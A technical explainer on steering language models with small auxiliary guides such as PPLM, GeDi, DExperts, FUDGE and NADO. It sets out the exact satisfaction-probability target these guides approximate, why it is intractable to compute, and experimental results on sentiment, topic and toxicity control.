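# Auxiliary classifiers for steering language models (GeDi, FUDGE, NADO) and why they cannot guarantee that constraints are met

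## What it means to steer a language model with a second model

A large language model produces fluent text on almost any subject, but people often need that text to have some further property, such as being polite or containing three particular words. One way to get that property is to run a second, much smaller model (the *guide*) beside the large one (the *base model*). At each step, the guide scores the possible next words by how well they suit the property, and those scores raise or lower the base model's probabilities. The base model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) do not change.

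Three designs became standard. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) trains a small language model on labelled text and uses it to compare how likely each next word is under the wanted and unwanted labels. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished text will have the wanted property. NADO, introduced in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2022), trains the second model on the base model's own output, labelled by a yes-or-no test.

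GeDi, FUDGE and NADO all date from the era of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, but researchers still use the approach with newer models. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Glandorf and colleagues that uses FUDGE to steer Meta's Llama model towards chosen points of English grammar. Each grammar skill has its own classifier, and the team kept those that reached at least 80% accuracy on hand-annotated examples.

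### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens: short strings of characters, often a whole word, sometimes a fragment of one or a punctuation mark. The text so far is the *prefix*. Given a prefix, the model computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and this list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. A decoding program picks one token from it, appends the token to the prefix and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of single steps:

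p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The network's last layer produces a number, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 1 to a token's logit therefore multiplies its odds against the other tokens by about 2.7. Most steering methods act at this stage.

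How to pick a token from the distribution is a separate choice. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after removing the less probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p.

In ordinary decoding, the program chooses each token before the rest of the text exists and never revises it. Much of the difficulty of steering comes from having to make these choices early when the constraint, such as politeness or the presence of three keywords, applies to the finished text.

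### Attributes and hard constraints

Suppose someone wants a polite English translation of a Spanish message. Politeness is an *attribute* of text. Text can be more or less polite, and readers may disagree about how polite it is. No short list of rules captures politeness, so in practice a classifier scores it. Yang and Klein studied a similar attribute, formality, by translating transcripts of Spanish phone conversations. They measured success as the average probability of "formal" that a separately trained classifier assigned to the output.

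A *hard constraint* is a yes-or-no requirement on the finished text. For example, a sentence might have to contain "car", "snow" and "drive". Any inflected form counts, so "the car drove through the snow" passes. A few lines of code can check this. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) takes the example from CommonGen, a standard test set.

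The *checker* is the rule or classifier that decides whether a text meets the request; Meng and colleagues call it the oracle. A cut-off on a classifier's score turns an attribute such as politeness into a yes-or-no test, so one method can handle both kinds of request. A sentence that passes the keyword checker contains the keywords, but a translation that passes a politeness checker may still be impolite, because the classifier can be wrong.

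### Ways to obtain such text

The simplest way to steer a language model is to put the request in the prompt. This now works very well for a single easy request. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), seven models complied with an instruction to use positive language in 99.55% to 100% of cases, as judged by a language model. Results are much worse when a prompt contains many requests. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave fifteen models between one and twelve rule-checked constraints per prompt. With eight constraints, the models met each individual one about 41% of the time and all eight together 5.7% of the time. The failures were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting every constraint is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. Even the strongest model tested, OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.5, succeeded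 less than half the time with seven constraints, and letting models retry up to five times allowed only one or two more constraints before success rates collapsed. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reports that wording matters too, with negated phrasings of the same request lowering compliance with exact word counts and keyword requirements.

Fine-tuning continues the base model's training on examples of the desired kind of text. Yang and Klein object that each new attribute may need its own round of training, and that the model tends to pick up other features of the examples along with the attribute.

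Rejection sampling generates whole texts and discards those that fail the checker. It preserves the base model's relative probabilities for acceptable texts, but if only one text in ten thousand complies, each success takes ten thousand attempts on average.

The remaining option is to reweight tokens during generation, as a guide does. Suppose that after the prefix "Do you" the base model gives "want" a probability of 0.8 and "prefer" 0.2, and that a guide for formality scores the two words 0.2 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.16 and 0.18, which become about 0.47 and 0.53 when rescaled to sum to one. The more formal word is now more likely, but "want" will still come up nearly half the time.

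### Weighted decoding

The idea of adjusting scores token by token is older than GeDi. Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017), in *Hafez*, used it in a poetry generator with sliders for style. For each candidate word *w*, the program computed

score(w) = score of the text so far + log p(w) + Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(w)

where each fᵢ measures one feature of the word and each wᵢ is the weight the user gives that feature. There were eight features, among them curse words, alliteration, word length, sentiment and a list of words to encourage or ban. The ban carried a weight of −5. Since the score is a logarithm, that divides the word's probability by about 148, a heavy penalty that a sufficiently apt word can still overcome. Metre and rhyme got stricter treatment. The program first built a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects a string of words, and the generator could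 only follow paths that the automaton allowed.

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied weighted decoding to a chatbot and ran into the method's main weakness, that every feature has to belong to a single word. To make the bot ask more questions, the researchers rewarded question marks and words such as "how" and "what". Strong rewards produced "What???????". Penalizing the same words suppressed harmless statements such as "I'm learning how to knit". The researchers also rewarded rare words to make replies more specific. A modest weight turned a bland answer to a law student into a sensible follow-up question, but a larger one produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test".

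Yang and Klein later tested a simple version on topic control, adding a fixed bonus to every word on a topic list. The output often degenerated into repeating the list. Human raters gave it 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, and it used fewer topic-related words from outside the list than unsteered GPT-2 did.

A trained classifier can replace the hand-made features. *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2018) combined several such classifiers with a text generator in one decoding score, and human judges preferred its text to the baselines' by a wide margin. But Krause and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier has to process every candidate token separately, so scoring a full vocabulary takes tens of thousands of classifier runs for each token of output.

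### PPLM

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, took a different route. Their method, PPLM, leaves the output scores alone at first and changes the base model's hidden states, the internal numbers that the network computes from the prefix and uses for every later prediction. For each new token the procedure runs as follows:

1. The base model processes the prefix, and a small attribute model estimates from the hidden states how likely the text is to have the attribute.
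2. The program computes the gradient of that estimate, meaning the direction in which a small change to the hidden states would raise it most, and takes a step that way. It repeats this 3 to 10 times.
3. The base model computes a new next-token distribution from the altered states, and the program samples from it.

Without a check, these steps drive the text into gibberish that the classifier scores highly. PPLM therefore penalises distance from the original next-token distribution and mixes some of that distribution back in at the end. A strength setting controls how strongly PPLM steers the text, and at zero the base model is unchanged. The attribute model can be a list of topic words or a single trained layer with about a thousand parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that it steered.

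Human raters judged how often the output matched the requested topic or sentiment:

| Method | On topic | Right sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 18.9% |
| PPLM, one sample | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| PPLM, best of several samples | 51.7% | 73.7% |

The figures for weighted decoding come from a separate round of rating, in which PPLM's best-of-several version scored 47.8% and 61.1%. Weighted decoding did not improve control of sentiment. PPLM clearly did better, although more than half of its gain on sentiment (34 of 54 percentage points) came from generating several texts and keeping the one its classifier scored highest. Even with this selection, about a quarter of the outputs missed the target.

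PPLM was also slow. Krause and colleagues timed it on the largest GPT-2 at 3.116 seconds per token, against 0.060 for the base model alone. At those speeds, a 256-token passage takes 13 minutes instead of 15 seconds. Yang and Klein tested PPLM on a stricter task, completing Shakespearean couplets with correct metre, a rhyme and a sentence ending, and none of its 154 attempts met all three requirements.

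The three later designs each addressed a different fault in this earlier work. Krause and colleagues wanted faster generation, and GeDi reduced the time to 0.095 seconds per token. Yang and Klein, who designed FUDGE, criticised existing methods for optimising for the attribute in the very next token rather than in the finished text. Meng and colleagues, who designed NADO, objected to training the guide on outside data, which may be quite unlike the text the base model produces.

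### A guarantee is different from a high rate

A generation method *guarantees* a constraint if no output that it can produce with non-zero probability violates it. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for generating computer programs, uses the equivalent term from logic and calls such decoding sound. A guarantee is a property of the procedure, so it can be proved before anyone runs the program. A compliance rate is measured on a sample, and no sample is large enough to establish a guarantee. If a method passes 1,000 independent tests without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level.

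In the example above, the guide left "want" with a probability of 0.47. A better guide might have lowered that to 0.001, but only *masking*, which sets the probability of a forbidden token to exactly zero, removes it. In weighted decoding, masking corresponds to a weight of minus infinity instead of Hafez's −5.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of control on 194 Italian cards from Taboo, a party game where a player describes a word without using certain others. Google's small Gemma 3 model followed the rules on 34.0% of cards when it was not given the forbidden words, 91.2% when the prompt listed them, and 98.5% when the program masked them. Pushing the model's internal states away from the forbidden concepts, an approach similar to PPLM, reached only 55.7%.

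Masking fell short of 100%, and almost all the remaining failures were descriptions that gave away the target word itself, which was not on the masked list. A guarantee covers only the constraint as written, so a method without one can still score higher in a test. With reasoning switched on, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 97.4% from a prompt alone and 92.3% under masking.

Masking can also fail when it checks only whether the next token immediately breaks the rules. Dang and colleagues tested this common form on function calls, which are short structured commands that another program must read. Only 95.26% to 99.20% of outputs were valid, because a text can follow the rules at every step and still reach its length limit before it is complete. When the masking also checked whether the text could still reach a valid ending within the limit, 100% of outputs were valid in every setting, as its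 design guarantees.

Dang and colleagues write that GeDi, FUDGE and NADO "provide no guarantees on exact constraint satisfaction". Yang and Klein had already said this about FUDGE, and the "almost perfect" keyword inclusion that Meng and colleagues report for NADO is a success rate, not a guarantee. A translation service can tolerate one curt sentence in a hundred, but at that rate software that makes a million function calls a day would have ten thousand failures. A guarantee alone is worth little, since a program that always prints "car snow drive" satisfies a constraint to include those three words. The text must also be something the base model would plausibly have produced.

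## The exact quantity that every guide tries to estimate

Only one distribution over texts guarantees that every output complies while preserving the base model's relative probabilities among compliant texts. Rejection sampling produces this distribution, but it often has to generate too many texts to be practical. A guide is meant to produce the same distribution token by token. To do so, it needs the *satisfaction probability* of each candidate token, which is the chance that the base model, continuing freely from the prefix plus that token, ends with a text that complies.

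In a toy model that writes two-word texts, the first word is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The second word satisfies the constraint with probability 0.01 after A and 0.5 after B. Out of 1,000 texts, about 900 begin with A, of which 9 comply, and about 100 begin with B, of which 50 comply. Rejection sampling keeps these 59 texts, so 15.3% of its output begins with A and 84.7% with B. To match that without discarding any texts, a guide must change the first-word probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.153 and 0.847.

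### The target distribution

Let p(x) be the base model's probability for a whole text x, and let C(x) be 1 if x passes the checker and 0 if it fails. Adding up p(x) over all complying texts gives Z, the satisfaction probability before the first word, which is 0.059 in the example. The *target distribution* is

p\*(x) = p(x) · C(x) / Z

The probability of every violating text becomes zero. Every complying text becomes more probable by the same factor, about 17 in the example, so the ratio between the probabilities of any two complying texts doesn't change. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with sentences about where potatoes were first cultivated. If the base model gives "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times the probability of the same sentence about Africa, and both sentences comply, the ratio under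 the target distribution is still 100.

Many other distributions also always satisfy the constraint, such as the output of a program that only prints "car snow drive". *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a training reward of 1 for each passing output and 0 for each failing one gives no reason to prefer the target distribution to such a program. The two differ in how far they are from the base model.

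Meng and colleagues make that distance the basis of NADO, using a technique called posterior regularization. Among all distributions that give violating texts zero probability, they look for the one closest to the base model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

where the sum runs over all texts. It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise.

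The proof that the target distribution wins takes a few lines, which Kim and colleagues set out. Take any distribution q that never violates the constraint. Every text it can produce complies, and for complying texts p(x) = Z · p\*(x). Substituting this into the formula gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p\*) − log Z

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p\*. The target distribution is therefore the unique closest one, at a distance of −log Z.

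With natural logarithms, the distance in the two-word example is 2.83. If only one last word complies after each first word, a program that always prints B and its complying word is at a distance of 3.00 from the base model, and one that always prints A and its complying word is at 4.71. The formula also shows that the less often the base model meets a constraint, the further even the best steering must move from that model.

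Meng and colleagues write the KL divergence with its arguments reversed, as KL(p‖q), which is infinite for every q that always satisfies the constraint if the base model has any chance of violating it. Their solution is still correct for KL(q‖p).

### From whole texts to single tokens

A decoding program has to choose one token at a time, so it needs the target distribution in that form. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, supplies it. Write S(prefix) for the satisfaction probability of a prefix. Given that the finished text will comply, the probability that the next token is w is

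p\*(w | prefix) = p(w | prefix) · S(prefix + w) / S(prefix)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so a program can ignore it, multiply the other two factors and rescale the results to sum to one. For the first word of the example, the calculation runs as follows:

| First word | Base probability | Satisfaction probability after it | Product | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 15.3% |
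| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 84.7% |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.059 | 100% |

The same formula applies to the second word. After A, the complying word has probability 0.01 × 1 / 0.01 = 1, and every other word has probability 0.

This is the same multiplication that made "prefer" more likely than "want" in the earlier formality example, but with the exact satisfaction probability instead of a guide's score. Yang and Klein start from this formula and replace S with a classifier's estimate. Krause and colleagues use the same product but raise the guide's factor to a power greater than one, which gives the constraint more weight than Bayes' rule does. Squaring the satisfaction probabilities in the example would raise B from 84.7% to 99.6%.

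The satisfaction probability depends on the base model as well as the constraint. If a different model produced a complying last word half the time after either A or B, ideal steering would leave the first word's probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. This dependence on the base model is why Meng and colleagues object to training a guide on outside data.

Satisfaction probabilities at neighbouring steps are tied together by a *consistency equation*:

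S(prefix) = Σ p(w | prefix) · S(prefix + w)

The satisfaction probability of a prefix is the average of the satisfaction probabilities of its one-token extensions, weighted by how likely the base model is to choose each. In the example, 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059. If a set of scores violates this equation, at least one of them is wrong, and NADO's training penalises such violations.

In principle, the equation also gives a way to calculate S. For a finished text, S is 1 or 0. Averaging those values gives S for every prefix one token shorter, and repeating the step leads back to the empty prefix. *LatticeBridge* (2026), a paper on generating structured sequences, writes out this backward recursion for a neural model combined with a finite automaton. Probability theorists had the idea long before language models existed, and they call the resulting reweighting a Doob h-transform. *Attention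 Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) uses that name for the exact way to make a language model follow a grammar.

### What exact values would guarantee

Applying the token formula at every step multiplies the base model's probability for the text by a chain of ratios:

S(x₁)/Z · S(x₁x₂)/S(x₁) · … · C(x)/S(x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Each intermediate S appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel. This leaves p(x) · C(x) / Z, the target distribution. Meng and colleagues also prove that no other token-by-token rule produces it.

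A text that violates the constraint has C(x) = 0, so its probability is exactly zero. That meets the definition of a guarantee.

The program also cannot run into a dead end. If a prefix has a positive satisfaction probability, the consistency equation requires at least one of its extensions to have one too. If texts cut off by a length limit count as failures, the formula steers away from them too. The only precondition is that Z is above zero, meaning that the base model can satisfy the constraint at all.

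Masking alone ensures that every output complies, but the outputs appear in the wrong proportions. Both A and B can still lead to a complying text, so a mask leaves the first word's probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. It then forces a complying last word, so 90% of the outputs begin with A instead of the correct 15.3%. Alpay and Senturk prove the general point with a similarly small example, a grammar that allows only the strings "a" and "ba". Masking starts with "b" 40% of the time instead of the correct 6% or so. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) attributes such errors to each step ignoring the probability of valid continuations.

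In ordinary prose, masking and ideal steering differ well before any forbidden word appears. Kim and colleagues give the example of a ban on "malaria". A mask does nothing until the base model might write the word, and by then the sentence may already read "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of". Ideal steering makes that opening less likely.

The guarantee depends on the checker giving a yes or no. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) extends the derivation to attributes that a classifier scores between 0 and 1. The satisfaction probability then becomes the average score over all continuations, and the token formula stays the same. But a finished text that scores 0.1 keeps a tenth of its original weight before rescaling, so even exact values would not remove it without a cut-off on the score.

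Some users may not want full compliance. Meng and colleagues give a version for a chosen rate, such as 80% of sentences being about sport. It scales the probabilities of complying texts up to a total of 0.8 and those of violating texts down to 0.2, keeping the relative odds within each group. At that rate, 31% of texts in the two-word example would start with A, roughly midway between 15.3% and 50%.

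Exact steering also reproduces the checker's mistakes, especially when the wanted property is rare. Suppose 1% of a model's translations are polite, and the checker accepts all of those and 2% of the rest. About 3% of translations then pass, and only a third of those are polite. The target distribution has the same proportion, so a perfect guide for this checker would produce impolite translations about two-thirds of the time.

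### Why nobody can compute it for a real model

The definition of the satisfaction probability is a sum over every way the text could continue:

S(prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix) · C(prefix + continuation)

The number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and ten tokens still to come, the sum has about 10⁴⁷ terms. The program would need to compute a new sum for every candidate token at every step.

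*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the calculation is often intractable even for a constraint as simple as requiring one keyword at the end of a sentence. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a text that must end with the phrase "so the answer is". Checking whether a finished text ends that way is trivial, but calculating how likely an unfinished text is to end that way requires adding up the probabilities of exponentially many continuations that end with the phrase.

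A required opening, by contrast, takes no extra computation, because the difficulty comes from conditions on text that has not been generated yet. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) points out that the program just starts from the required words and lets the model continue.

Pachet and Roy prove that the difficulty is more than a lack of clever programming. Their proof uses a constraint that could hardly be simpler: the text must end at exactly a given length. Take a logical formula with m true-or-false variables, and build a language model that works in two stages:

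1. It writes m random bits, which together assign a value to every variable.
2. If those values make the formula true, it ends the text at once. Otherwise it writes one more token before ending.

Each next-token probability is easy to calculate, because testing one set of values against a formula is quick. But the probability that the text ends immediately after the bits equals the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ, so anyone who could calculate it could count the solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, which puts it in a class of problems for which nobody has a fast general method and few computer scientists expect one.

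The theorem shows that the sum can be hard to compute even when next-token probabilities are easy to compute, so a shortcut would have to exploit some other feature of the model. Because the proof uses an artificial model and the theorem concerns the worst case, it does not show that the sum is hard for GPT-2 and some particular keyword. Kim and colleagues go further and prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that in general no efficient token-by-token model can match the target distribution.

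A small memory does help, because the backward recursion is fast when many prefixes can share one table entry. In a model with 1,000 possible states, the current state captures everything that matters about the past, so 1,000 entries per position are enough for a length constraint. Tracking a more complicated constraint with a finite automaton multiplies the table's size by the automaton's number of states, which is often manageable. But a neural language model's next-token distribution can depend on the entire prefix, and in the neural model of *LatticeBridge* the internal state varies continuously. Two different prefixes will almost never share an entry, so the table becomes as large as the set of prefixes.

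The probability therefore has to be estimated, which *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes as a trade-off between accuracy and computation. The direct approach is to have the base model finish the text many times from each candidate token and count how often it complies. If the satisfaction probability is 0.01, getting the typical error down to 10% of the true value takes about 9,900 continuations for each candidate. With only 100 continuations after A in the two-word example, there is a 37% chance that none complies. The estimate would then be zero, and the program would never choose A, although A should begin 15.3% of its texts.

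GeDi, FUDGE and NADO move most of this computation into training a guide. The guide then estimates the quantity for each candidate token with much less computation than sampling requires.

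## GeDi: comparing two small language models, one for the wanted class and one for the unwanted

GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", takes its scores from a small language model instead of an ordinary classifier. The small model trains on labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, with the label placed in front of each text. It learns to continue the same text as a positive or a negative review, depending on the label. GeDi runs it once under each label at every step, which amounts to comparing two language models. A word that is more likely under the positive label than under the negative one counts as evidence for the positive class.

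### One generation step

Write G⁺(text) for the probability that the guide gives a text under the wanted label, and G⁻(text) for its probability under the unwanted one. Krause and colleagues combine the two with Bayes' rule. If both labels are equally common, the *class probability* of the prefix followed by a word w is

g(w) = G⁺(prefix + w) / ( G⁺(prefix + w) + G⁻(prefix + w) )

Suppose the prefix is "The film was", the wanted label is positive, and only three words can follow. The guide finds the prefix equally likely under both labels, so only the next word makes a difference:

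| Next word | Base model | Guide, positive label | Guide, negative label | Class probability | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.857 | 39.3% |
| long | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.429 | 49.2% |
| dull | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 11.5% |

The last column is the base probability times the class probability, rescaled to sum to one. The probability of "great" nearly doubles, and the probability of "dull" falls by more than half.

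The two-label design makes GeDi fast. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token, which for GPT-2 means 50,257 runs per token of output. A language model scores the whole vocabulary in a single run, called a forward pass, so GeDi needs only two forward passes of the guide per output token, one for each label. It combines these scores with a running total for the prefix under each label to calculate how likely each candidate is to fit the wanted label.

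### Length normalization, the exponent and the filter

Krause and colleagues found that the plain formula works poorly on long texts. Evidence accumulates with every token, until the class probability is close to 0 or 1 whatever word comes next. If a 99-token prefix is 10,000 times as likely under the positive label as under the negative one, a neutral next word gets a class probability of 0.9999. A word five times as likely under the negative label still gets 0.9995, so multiplying by these scores has almost no effect.

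If the guide's near-certainty were justified, that would be fine, since the text would hardly need steering. But the guide is often overconfident, so GeDi shrinks the evidence in proportion to the length t of the text:

g(w) = G⁺(prefix + w)^(α/t) / ( G⁺(prefix + w)^(α/t) + G⁻(prefix + w)^(α/t) )

The guide learns the scale α during training. If α were 10, the two words in the example would score 0.715 and 0.681.

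An exponent ω then strengthens the guidance:

steered probability of w ∝ p(w | prefix) · g(w)^ω

Krause and colleagues set ω to 30 in their experiments. With that exponent, the gap between 0.715 and 0.681 reduces the second word's probability, relative to the first word's, to 23% of what it was. Without length normalization, the same exponent would reduce it only to 99%.

*Air-Decoding* (2023) studies a steering rule of the same form and reports that fluency falls as the exponent rises and guidance gets stronger. It calls this problem attribute collapse. More of the chosen words then suit the attribute but are unlikely under the base model.

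The third adjustment is a filter that deletes low-scoring words:

1. The program ranks all tokens by class probability and keeps them from the top down until they hold at least a share ρ of the steered probability.
2. It also keeps every other token whose class probability is above a threshold τ.
3. It sets the probability of all remaining tokens to zero and rescales the rest.

The usual settings were ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.8. In the film example, even with an exponent of 1, "great" has 39.3% of the steered probability and is the only word above the threshold, so the filter removes the other two and the program always writes "great". This is masking, but it depends on the guide's estimates, so it can remove a harmless word that scores low and keep a harmful one that scores high. If every candidate scores badly, the filter still keeps the best of them.

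### Training the guide

A model trained only to predict the next word can be a poor classifier. Most of what it has to learn, such as grammar and common phrases, is the same under both labels, and the differences that matter for steering contribute little to the training loss. Krause and colleagues therefore mix two losses:

L = λ · L_LM + (1 − λ) · L_class

L_LM = − average over texts of (1/T) · Σ log G(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, correct label)

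L_class = − average over texts of log g(correct label | whole text)

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss, where T is the length of a text. L_class is high when Bayes' rule, applied to the guide's length-normalized probabilities, gives the correct label a low probability. With λ = 1, the guide is a plain label-conditioned language model. The main experiments used λ = 0.6 for sentiment and toxicity and 0.8 for topics.

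Krause and colleagues report that adding the classification loss made the guide better at classifying text but worse at predicting it. This is acceptable because the base model supplies the fluency.

### What the class probability measures

With plain Bayes' rule, the class probability refers to the finished text. If a process tosses a coin to choose a label and then generates a whole text from the guide under that label, g(w) is the share of texts beginning with the prefix and w that were produced under the wanted label. It is therefore a satisfaction probability for this hypothetical process rather than for the base model.

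In the film example, the guide gives "great", "long" and "dull" probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, averaged over the two labels. Weighting the three words' class probabilities by these figures gives 0.5, the class probability of the prefix, as the consistency equation requires. Weighting them by the base model's probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gives 0.436, so the guide's scores cannot all be correct satisfaction probabilities for the base model.

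The error can change which words the program favours. In film reviews, "long" is often a complaint, so a guide trained on reviews lowers the word's probability. But when the base model is continuing a novel, "long" may describe a road and have no bearing on whether the passage ends happily.

The adjustments make the score even harder to interpret as the probability that the text will comply. Length normalization moved the class probability of the 100-token text from 99.99% to about 72% without any new evidence about how the text would end. The exponent also departs from Bayes' rule, because raising a probability to the power of 30 gives the chance that thirty independent attempts all succeed, which is much stricter than requiring one text to comply. After both changes, the score is better understood as a steering signal tuned to work well than as a forecast.

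### The original experiments

Krause and colleagues used the medium version of GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, to guide the largest version, with 1.5 billion. The program always chose the most probable token after steering, with a penalty for repetition. Generating each token took 0.095 seconds, about 58% longer than with the base model alone, but generation was 33 times as fast as with PPLM.

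The sentiment experiment tested whether a guide trained on film reviews could steer other kinds of writing. The researchers gave each system the openings of 50 book chapters and asked crowdworkers to rate the continuations from 1 to 5 for positivity and for resemblance to a book. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.18 for positivity and 4.18 for resemblance.

| Method | Positivity, positive target | Positivity, negative target | Book-like, positive target | Book-like, negative target |
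|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, mixed loss | 3.65 | 1.98 | 4.19 | 4.02 |
| GeDi, language-modelling loss only | 3.85 | 1.85 | 4.11 | 3.62 |
| PPLM | 3.53 | 2.62 | 4.14 | 3.96 |
| Mixed-loss guide writing alone | 3.36 | 2.15 | 2.92 | 2.68 |

Raters thought more than 60% of the texts the guide generated alone resembled film reviews. When the same guide steered GPT-2, 2% of the positive texts and 7% of the negative ones did. Comparing the two labels removes much of what all reviews have in common, since words such as "film" and "actor" are likely under both. The guide could steer the sentiment of fiction even though its scores did not predict what GPT-2 would write.

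GeDi outperformed PPLM mostly when steering toward negative text. It lowered positivity by 1.20 points from the unsteered level, compared with 0.56 for PPLM. When steering toward positive text, GeDi raised positivity by only 0.47 points and PPLM by 0.35. With two ratings for each of 50 texts, that small difference is weak evidence that GeDi is better at positive steering.

For toxicity, the guide learned from online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The prompts were openings of toxic comments, chosen to invite aggressive replies without being plainly toxic themselves. Raters scored 100 outputs per system from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), and scored language quality from 1 to 4:

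| Method | Toxicity | Language quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 1.45 | 3.23 |
| GeDi, mixed loss | 1.17 | 3.44 |
| GeDi, language-modelling loss only | 1.13 | 3.25 |

Steering cut the average toxicity score's excess over the minimum of 1 by more than 60%, with no loss of quality. But some toxicity remained, as the average was still 1.17, the same as 83 harmless and 17 mildly toxic texts would give.

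The toxicity guide also made some texts stop mid-sentence at first. Krause and colleagues suspected that the guide could not classify a text as non-toxic with high confidence until the text had ended, so steering favoured ending it early. They fixed this by giving the guide a prior bias towards the non-toxic label. Exact steering would also make a safe ending somewhat more likely, but the exponent exaggerates the effect. If stopping scored 1 and continuing scored 0.95, the exact formula would multiply the odds of stopping by 1.05, while an exponent of 30 would multiply them by 4.7.

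The topic experiment covered four kinds of news. To keep the comparison between two labels, the researchers put a topic name in front of each article and trained the guide to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones. At generation time the program supplies the desired topic and steers towards "true". The resulting guide also worked on some topics absent from its training data. Raters scored 100 texts per topic and system for relevance, from 1 to 5, and for language quality, from 1 to 4:

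| Topic | Relevance, unsteered | Relevance, GeDi | Quality, unsteered | Quality, GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.95 | 4.41 | 3.44 | 3.21 |
| Science and technology | 1.97 | 3.45 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| Sports | 1.31 | 3.81 | 3.49 | 3.44 |
| World | 2.75 | 3.99 | 3.44 | 3.39 |

Relevance rose and quality dropped slightly for every topic. The drop in quality was largest for business, which also reached the highest relevance. The prompts were openings of news articles, often unrelated to the requested topic, which made the task harder.

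Topics also gave the clearest support for the mixed training loss. A separate classifier judged 61% of outputs to be on topic when the guide was trained on language modelling alone and 74% with the mixed loss, which still left about a quarter off topic. For sentiment and toxicity, the guide trained on language modelling alone steered slightly more strongly, and the mixed loss mainly improved the quality of the text or made it more book-like.

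### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, proposed a close relative of GeDi that skips the class probability. They fine-tune one small language model on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text with the unwanted one (the anti-expert). At each step, the program adds the difference between their logits to the base model's logits. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

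steered probability of w ∝ p(w | prefix) · ( expert probability of w / anti-expert probability of w )^β

where β sets the strength. Liu and colleagues used 2.0 for toxicity and 3.2 for sentiment.

DExperts can be applied to the film example by treating the guide's two columns as an expert and an anti-expert. "Great" is six times as likely under the expert as under the anti-expert, so with β = 1 its weight rises sixfold and its final probability is 73%, compared with 39% under plain GeDi. GeDi's class probability cannot exceed 1, so a word that strongly suggests the wanted class gains at most a factor of two over a word with a class probability of 0.5. The ratio in DExperts has no upper limit. It also depends only on the next word's probabilities given the prefix, whereas GeDi's score includes the evidence accumulated over the whole text.

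Because the ratio between the two small models' probabilities has no limit, it can favor a word that makes no sense in context. Both models may give such a word a tiny probability, but the expert's may still be a hundred times larger than the other model's. DExperts therefore first uses top-k or top-p selection to keep only the base model's more probable tokens, then reweights those.

The anti-expert can also work without a trained expert, using the base model instead. This was enough to reduce toxicity, but it controlled sentiment poorly. On neutral prompts, steering away from negative text made 60.7% of outputs positive, compared with 50.0% for unsteered GPT-2. On prompts that normally led to negative text, only 4.4% of the steered outputs were positive. Avoiding negative words often produces neutral text instead of positive text.

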